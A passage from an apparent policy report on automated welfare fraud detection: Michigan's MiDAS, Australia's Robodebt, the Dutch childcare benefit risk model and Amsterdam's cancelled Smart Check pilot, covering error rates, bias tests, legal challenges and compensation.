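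The last two rows are the best basis for a comparison because they come from the same completed review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, and leaves out 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals. Across both rows, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

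The reversal rate with an investigator was roughly half the rate without one. Cases were not randomly assigned to investigators, so the whole difference can't be attributed to their work. For example, their cases may have included more claimants who replied, and those replies could have provided evidence.

The two groups are also hard to separate. Staff had opened the fraud cases against all five claimants in the federal lawsuit. In three of those cases, according to the log, an automatic step labelled "batch" then moved the file from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". In Kristen Mendyk's case this took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., yet the agency's own witness said that an examiner had made the decision. If the agency's review counted such cases as involving an investigator, the 44% figure partly reflects the software's errors.

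A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. Someone overpaid by $5,000 through an honest mistake might have to repay $5,000, but a fraud finding could raise the debt to $25,000 before interest.

Some of the accused had committed fraud. Gerdes describes a bankruptcy case in which Barrid Green had held a part-time job with the city of Grand Rapids while certifying week after week that he was not working. After a full trial, the judge ruled that bankruptcy would not cancel his debt of $7,984 or his penalties of $31,416. But the judge refused to rely on the agency's original finding, because nothing showed who the examiner was or whether that person had considered Green's answers.

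### Why findings with staff involvement were also wrong

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases that involved staff.

In 72% of these cases, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The state agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often slow to do. Some of these people may therefore have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had no adequate evidence of it.

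An examiner could confirm that an averaged figure conflicted with the claimant's report, but not that the claimant had worked in a particular week. Confirming that required a payslip or a call to the employer, and the agency's rules allowed a finding without either. All the other reasons together account for about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the 14,454 cases reviewed by then, so most of the errors in this group came from one bad rule that staff and software shared. Automation bias is therefore an incomplete explanation, because even a sceptical examiner who followed the rule would have reached the wrong result.

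Another 15% of the reversals followed new information that the agency obtained by contacting the claimant. In 7.5%, useful information had arrived after the original decision and was in the file. More time, or a second review before the penalty took effect, might have prevented these errors. In a further 5%, there had been no overpayment, so fraud was impossible under the agency's own rules.

Michelle Davison's case shows how staff could handle a file repeatedly without correcting its problems. Employees' names appear beside nearly every step in the log. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address in Flint where she said she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice sent there. In December 2014 she called the agency and gave a new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, but seventeen days later it sent a fraud finding to the new address. She won a late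 appeal in May 2017.

Faulty records may also have misled staff. Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem transferring data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS. An examiner who relied on a file with missing data would have had no independent record to check it against.

### Who found the errors

Claimants and their lawyers reported the problem before the state's auditors did. In May 2015, the social policy researcher Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed workers, wrote in a memorandum to the US Department of Labor that the state unemployment agency was accusing people of fraud who had tried in good faith to report their wages. Some, they wrote, learned of the charge only when the agency was about to take their money.

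Appeal judges saw many of these cases, but could correct them only one at a time and only if the claimant appealed. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August, 22 months after they began, and required trained staff to make the findings instead.

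For a report published in April 2016, the state Auditor General's staff sampled 60 of the 60,324 fraud findings and found that 46 concerned claimants who had not replied. Those 46 findings involved 22 people, whom the agency had charged $184,795 in penalties. The auditors said the agency's attempts to reach them had met state and federal requirements, but that it should have tried harder. They also found that notices gave no reasons for concluding that a claimant had lied, and the agency agreed that notices should include them.

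### Lawsuits, refunds and repairs

In early 2017, the state settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, and agreed to suspend collections under the automated system and review its findings. The agency finished the review that August, two years after the shutdown, and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. This is stronger than requiring a human signature, because an examiner could sign after merely confirming the discrepancy, which adds no evidence.

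Refunds did not compensate people for the harm of losing the money. Bauserman had sued in state court on 9 September 2015, and the agency declared its findings against him void three weeks later. His class action took another seven years. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. This excluded people whose money the agency had begun taking in the system's first seventeen months. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their right to due process. Two dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third objected to the majority's new test for allowing damages and would have denied damages under an older one.

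In October 2022, nine years after MiDAS began accusing people, the state agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). The federal case against the contractors and officials achieved less. The district court refused to let the five claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected. In June 2023 a divided appeals court strongly criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders would not face a jury trial (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

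Later audits found errors in claimants' favour. The agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had set penalties too low about half the time and might have missed $840 million, because it had programmed the fraud software incorrectly. The pandemic brought a surge in claims and new federal programmes, so putting staff back in charge does not by itself explain these losses. They do show that the agency still had trouble checking its own software years after the scandal. In December 2023, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) called the technology "antiquated" and said the agency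 would replace it.

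## Australia: Robodebt and the removal of the human check

Like Michigan's system, Australia's Robodebt scheme created debts by averaging income, but often over a whole year rather than a quarter. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 under several official names, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. She found that officials had evidence of both the arithmetical error and the legal problem before the scheme began.

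### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, had long compared the income that recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Before 2015 it picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this review. Officers seldom averaged income, and usually did so only when the recipient agreed that the result was accurate. This account is from the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

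Robodebt began with a plan for 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years. The department now sent the recipient a letter with the employer's income figure and asked for an explanation online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy or confirmed the figure, the department spread the income evenly across the period to calculate a debt, and could add a 10% penalty. Michigan, by contrast, treated a failure to reply as fraud.

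This reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Letters went to old addresses, or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, and managers told compliance officers to direct recipients online too. Many people confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, with no warning that the department would then average it.

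After the full online launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had raised debts calculated using averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then has no work and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly declares that she earned nothing while claiming. Her employer reports $26,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment. Averaging that total over 26 fortnights assigns her $1,000 in each, including the 13 when she had no income.

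Real benefit rates vary, so this example uses a full payment of $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $300. The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $300) = $350 a fortnight, or $4,550 over 13 fortnights. With the penalty, it would bill her $5,005, although she owes nothing.

Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she claimed nothing then, so there is no underpayment to offset the debt. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits for 13 of those fortnights would have the same $26,000 on the tax record, but would really owe the $4,550. Distinguishing between the two people requires payslips or similar evidence.

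Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people with uneven earnings were doing the part-time and casual work that the law encouraged. Parliament had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage benefit recipients to take such work, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

When the department tested the method in 2014, just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some differences may have been small, but the test showed that an average could not replace a calculation from real fortnightly earnings. The public debate in 2017 was instead about a 20% error rate, which critics inferred from the department's statement that about 80% of its letters had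 ended in a debt. The true error rate was probably higher, because many of the people counted in the 80% owed a debt only according to the average.

### What staff reported and what they could do

In the manual version, which began in July 2015, officers handled cases themselves and could raise a debt from tax data alone if the recipient did not respond. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw that this process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then more senior managers. She wrote that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", as quoted in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

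In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that the way it assessed income had not changed. Taylor wrote directly to Campbell that it had changed dramatically. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor retired that July. According to The Canberra Times, she had warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people.

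More senior staff could also face hostility for disagreeing. Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. The Canberra Times reported that, in testimony about an attempt to switch off the automation, she recalled a deputy secretary screaming at her for about an hour.

The government later restored some human work. The online system failed so badly that the department hired large numbers of short-term and agency staff to deal with enquiries. In 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, also required a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. The department suspended averaging in some cases from February to August, then resumed it. Over the next three financial years, it used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations. According to the Australian Government's response to the Commission,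 the version that began in early 2017 accounted for 681,292 reviews, and most people were targeted after that point, so most of the reviews took place after the manual step returned.

### Savings targets and legal advice

The government expected the 2015 package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government seems to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies were unpaid debts. But a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and the old reviews had probably already recovered most of the money.

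In a pilot in May and June 2015, about 60% of the 2,600 recipients did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. A manager decided not to send the department's head a draft brief on the results. Because Robodebt calculated debts from averaged income when people did not respond, the low response rate should have been another warning to officials to expect large numbers of these debts.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law, had already advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015, Morrison received a brief stating that the plan would need new legislation, and he authorised further work. By early March, the Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25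 March.

When public criticism grew in January 2017, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice. The Commission found that Campbell stopped work on the advice because she was concerned that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. At Social Services, an in-house lawyer wrote that the government could use averaging "as a last resort", without citing any law or case that allowed it.

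Social Services first gave the Ombudsman only this new advice. When his office pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 document and falsely said that the process had since changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. This outside check ended up protecting the scheme, largely because the Ombudsman relied for evidence on the departments he was investigating.

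In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the bill but did not have the advice finalised and did not act on it.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal if they could work out what the department had done, and several won. On 8 March 2017, for example, a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave insufficient evidence of a debt.

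The department did not appeal. In cases like this, it followed the tribunal's order for the individual, usually by seeking other evidence of income, and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Human Services should have referred rulings of this importance to Social Services, which could have appealed to get the law clarified. Human Services did not refer one until mid-2018.

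The government tried to keep the question out of the courts as well. Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. In March, government lawyers advised that she had good prospects of success, and the department tried to end the case by using other evidence to reduce her debt to zero. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June.

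In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The minister heard of this opinion five weeks later. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts from averages alone. Soon afterwards the government settled the Amato case, and the court declared that such data could not establish a debt.

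### Refunds, misconduct findings and compensation

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly $1,960 each, and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. The mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence to the Commission, which was confident that there had been other such deaths.

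In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people whom Holmes had referred to it. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

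An earlier class action settled for $112 million, before the Commission uncovered what officials knew. In June 2026 a judge approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 people, or $3,800 each on average, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the written-off debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government had no lawful basis to demand. In September 2026 the government planned a law to exempt the compensation from tax and benefit income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

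### What changed in the rules on automation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when they used automation, give them a clear route to review, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Commission also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit these systems. It called for managers to consult frontline staff and respond to their feedback, for important tribunal rulings to be brought to senior officials' attention, and for first-level rulings to be made public.

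In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle. (The Commission's list has a 57th, on access to Cabinet documents, which the government treated as a closing observation.) The acceptance committed it to little on automation. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government would "consider" drafting a framework and setting up an audit body, and the Commission had asked it only to consider these steps. The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* mentioned funding to develop the framework.

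An April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily argued that nothing had changed on either recommendation. It described newer assessment systems in which a reviewer who finds a problem can order another assessment but cannot make the final decision. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented other recommendations, on the budget process and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman.

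### Was the rule or the automation at fault?

A defender of automation could say that Robodebt's real fault was an unlawful rule, because dividing a year's pay by 26 gives the same answer whether a person or a computer does it. The history partly supports this. Officers applied the same rule in the manual version, and the manual step added in 2017 did not stop the averaging.

Holmes nevertheless called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Officers could average income before 2015 too, but they rarely needed to because they could get the real figures from employers. The government had to remove that investigative work to make its savings.

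If a proper review takes three hours, the old 20,000 reviews a year would occupy about 35 full-time officers, but 20,000 a week would take about 1,600. The department could not have kept the old check at that scale without hiring far more staff, and many of the debts might have been smaller than the cost of recovering them. As in Michigan, automation made it cheap to apply a bad rule to far more people.

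For a human check to be useful, staff would have needed time to obtain fortnightly pay records and authority to close a case without a debt if nobody could find those records. In the example above, one call to the employer could have saved the woman $5,005. Such a check would also have left some real overpayments unrecovered, as the old system did.

People had already done much of the checking of the scheme as a whole. The 2014 comparison revealed the inaccuracy, the pilot revealed the lack of replies from recipients, and Taylor described the consequences. But the people who found these problems could not halt the scheme, and the officials who could were under pressure to deliver the savings. An independent audit body might have found the 2014 comparison and made it public. The Commission's recommendation would give that body the power to monitor and audit automated systems, but does not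 mention a power to stop them.

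## The Netherlands: childcare benefit checks and Amsterdam's cancelled welfare model

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used an algorithm to select childcare benefit applications that looked wrong. A caseworker then examined each one, a step that Robodebt's designers had removed. The office still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, largely because of rules and manual investigations that did not depend on the algorithm. In 2023, Amsterdam tested its own model on live welfare applications, measured the results and stopped within months.

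### Which applications the tax office's model selected

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax office's benefits division pays in advance, based on what parents expect to earn, and settles the final amount afterwards, so some repayments are normal.

In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the risk model in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then compared each new or changed application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, and assigned it a risk score between 0 and 1.

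Once a month, the office's computers automatically turned draft decisions into payments, after holding back the applications with the highest scores. Staff said the top 100 went to caseworkers. The office also said that caseworkers in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, then those with the next highest scores.

The director of the benefits division said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents a large year-end repayment. That is a sensible aim for a system that pays first and checks later. But the caseworker could not see which indicators had produced the score, and the tax office told the authority that the caseworker did not know why the system had selected the file.

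Telling caseworkers why a score was high would have made the check quicker and fairer. Suppose a mother's score was high because her child's nursery was 40 kilometres from home. A caseworker who knew this could have phoned her, learned that the nursery was next to her workplace and released the payment. Without a reason, the caseworker had to search the whole file for something wrong or ask the parent for proof of everything, and the office could withhold the payment in the meantime.

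Parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The caseworkers could not have explained why the model had selected them.

### The nationality indicator

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The director said not having it raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score by itself. The model counted people with dual nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013. Surviving documents confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018, when the office removed it because retraining showed it no longer helped to predict errors.

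Foreign parents must live in the country lawfully to receive childcare benefit, so nationality has some bearing on eligibility, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A Polish nurse registered in Utrecht had the same right to the benefit as a Dutch colleague, but she would have received a higher score even if all their other details were identical. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information, and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

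Amnesty International called the use of the citizenship indicator racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen is asking about nationality. It is harder to tell how many extra foreign parents were selected because of the indicator, since every score combined dozens of indicators.

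### How a small error became a large debt

A caseworker who found a mistake had to apply unusually harsh rules. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax office depart from the rules in distressing or unforeseen cases. The cabinet refused because it thought the office would have to work like a machine and exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament passed the law without the clause, according to *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

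The law also left an important article, Article 26, open to interpretation. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, said this article played a part in the "all-or-nothing" approach, under which parents could lose the whole benefit over a small shortcoming, such as a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late or incomplete payment of their own share of the costs.

Suppose a low-income mother's childcare cost €12,000 a year. She received 96% of this, or €11,520, and owed the remaining €480 herself, but paid only €400. If the office had reduced her benefit in proportion to the costs she had covered, she would have repaid 96% of the missing €80, about €77. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she had to repay the full €11,520. A high earner with the same bill and shortfall would have received, and had to repay, only about €4,000, so the rule demanded the most from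 the families least able to repay.

A second rule made such debts harder to pay. If the office had labelled parents as fraudsters and they had to repay more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that they had acted with intent or gross negligence. They then lost the right to pay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that officials used this threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The rule removed the judgment about intent, which was the part of the decision that most needed a person.

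A 2020 inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives found that the law did not require the all-or-nothing approach, but that the administrative courts upheld it until October 2019. Until then, a caseworker who thought a debt was absurd had no hardship clause to invoke, and a parent who appealed was likely to lose.

### Manual investigations and the blacklist

The model probably selected only a minority of the parents caught up in the scandal. If it sent caseworkers 100 applications a month, it sent about 7,200 in six years. Nearly 35,000 parents faced false accusations of fraud over a similar period, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. Even if every selected application had led to a false accusation, the model would account for only about a fifth of the accused parents.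 The share could be higher if many applications scored above 0.8.

Other cases began with tips from people. In 2013 the tax office set up a team, known as CAF, to look for organised fraud, often by childcare agencies. The police, health services or another tax department would report, for example, that a childminder's recorded hours did not add up, and the team then investigated the parents who used the agency as a group. The Tweede Kamer's 2020 inquiry examined this "80/20" approach, in which officials accepted the risk of acting against honest parents who had no chance of escaping it.

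Nationality also played a part in searches that staff ran without the model. They checked the database to see whether applications from particular nationalities had increased. In one case described by Amnesty International, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

The two kinds of check were partly linked. The CAF team sometimes looked up the model's scores to see whether a tip involved many high-risk applications. The tax office said it did not use the scores to choose CAF cases, but a cluster of high scores could have strengthened a suspicion that started elsewhere. Part of each score came from the nationality indicator.

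The tax office also recorded suspicions of fraud on a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening. A list like this can do harm without a model, because the suspicion stays on record after the original case is over. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "Blind to People and the Law", treats the blacklist and the risk model as two of eight separate cases. It concludes that structural failings in this kind of supervision caused some groups to be suspected more often and violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

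The model itself harmed foreign parents by subjecting them to more suspicion, delay and paperwork. Under fairer repayment rules, a parent it wrongly selected might have lost only a few weeks' benefit and spent an afternoon looking for documents. The CAF investigations and the all-or-nothing debts would have continued without the model.

### Warnings that changed nothing

Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which set policy on the benefit, warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a heavy punishment for parents who did not know they had done anything wrong. The minister received letters about the problem over the following months. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on the harsh treatment of 232 families in one CAF case. Officials treated it as an isolated case whose problems they had already solved, according to the Tweede Kamer's 2020 inquiry.

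The tax office also misinformed its regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In July 2017 it said that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits division admitted that this answer was incorrect or incomplete. Australian officials also misled their ombudsman about Robodebt in 2017.

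The office had a financial reason not to look too closely at fraud allegations, because it had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. A caseworker who cleared a parent was, in effect, reducing the amount it could recover. The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry found that business cases of this sort led agencies to search for extra fraud even where there was none.

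When the committee presented its findings, its chair said that ministers and senior officials had had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the harm (van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*). The government resigned in January 2021. Late that year, the data protection authority fined the finance minister, as head of the tax office, €2.75 million, according to the trade publication Computable.

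### Compensation in 2026

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the office had wrongly accused. By the end of 2025 it had assessed every parent who applied, more than 69,000 in total. Many are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a house they had to sell or a job they lost.

On 1 June 2026 there were more than 20,000 claims for such losses, and the government expected about 26,000 eventually, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July. Under the original procedure, the remaining claims would have taken another ten to twenty years. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027, using settlements based largely on fixed amounts. After six months, its main new route had dealt with just over 500 parents, about 75 of whom had signed a settlement. At that pace the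 government will miss its target by a wide margin, so it is counting on the pace increasing sharply.

Some of the people compensated may not have been victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents whose benefit the office stopped because they had supposedly not replied to its letters. One ground for recognising them as victims is that the office had not assessed their cases individually, and it often could not show that it had written to them first.

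The state secretary responsible, Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the dispatch records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded. She refused to reopen the assessments, which would have put recognised victims back in uncertainty. Her objection to the records is reasonable, but without a new review nobody can give a reliable number. An agency that treats silence as proof against a claimant needs to record whether and how the claimant responded.

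### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, with the childcare scandal in mind. The best account is a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and ran analyses for them on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the technical results.

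Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and send suspicious ones to the investigations department. An investigator can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

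Smart Check was meant to take over the first caseworker's task. A human investigator would still examine each application it flagged, and a flag did not mean a rejection. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefit applications and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it relatively easy to see how each characteristic affects the score. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

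The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so any bias in their choices could carry over to the model. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such a sample can easily flag too many people.

### The bias tests

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, using figures from Lighthouse Reports.

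| Result of the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the others were labelled worth investigating. When two groups differ in this way, no realistic model can be equally fair to both on all four measures. Human bias may partly explain the difference, since the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

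The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It argued that unnecessary investigations are a burden that groups should share equally. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

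To correct the gap by nationality, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western applicants in the old files had a problem. If each non-Western case with a problem counts as 0.875 of a case, and each Western one as 1.167, both groups appear to have 52.5 problems. The developers give the cases without problems the opposite adjustment, so that each group still adds up to 100. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the model learns to treat characteristics that are more common among non-Western applicants as weaker signs of a problem.

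This worked on the test data. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and people without children grew, and the city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

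Amsterdam checked its model for bias. Rotterdam, which had also used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In 2023, journalists found that Rotterdam's model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, among others. Rotterdam has since suspended it.

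### Objections from the people it would score

Before the live test, Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. The city also carried out privacy, human rights and ethics assessments, according to its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients and advocates, opposed the plan. City staff first presented it to the council in autumn 2021. In response to the council's comments, staff used fewer characteristics and dropped age, but after two more meetings the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

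Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the group was too emotional ever to agree. But the objection based on the 3% figure was substantive, because most flags are likely to be wrong when fraud is this rare. The city could reply that it was also looking for errors, and that caseworkers already screened every application. Neither reply addresses the council's view that the city should not score people in this way at all, and no bias test could settle that disagreement.

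Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city planned to launch the pilot.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model failed both of the pilot's main criteria, because it was not free of bias and did not choose applications better than caseworkers did.

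The model flagged more people than the manual process, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right, so using it meant investigating more innocent people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which fits the high share of problem cases in the training data. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The bias was harder to explain. It had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Some of this may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 women and 66 men, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Still, the city had hoped to show that the model was fair, and de Koning acknowledged that the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating.

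Published accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The technical account says that the model fully replaced manual selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the technical account is right, the pilot lacked its most important comparison, and the judgment that the model did no better than caseworkers relies on the caseworkers' earlier results.

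De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for the city's social policy, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to end the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm was heavily biased. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

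Stopping was easier for Amsterdam than for the tax office. The city had said in advance what it would measure, had collected results by group and could go back to its old process the next day. Its €2.4 million in savings was only a projection, whereas the tax office needed its recoveries to pay for its detection work. In Amsterdam, the person who received the bad results also had the power to act on them. The city did not need a caseworker to notice the bias, which showed up only in the totals.

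The same features limit what other agencies can copy. Amsterdam could measure how many flags were false because investigators followed up on them within weeks. A child protection agency may have to wait years to learn whether it was right to close a report. The pilot also burdened some applicants, who were investigated because a model that did not work had flagged them.

### The caseworkers were biased too

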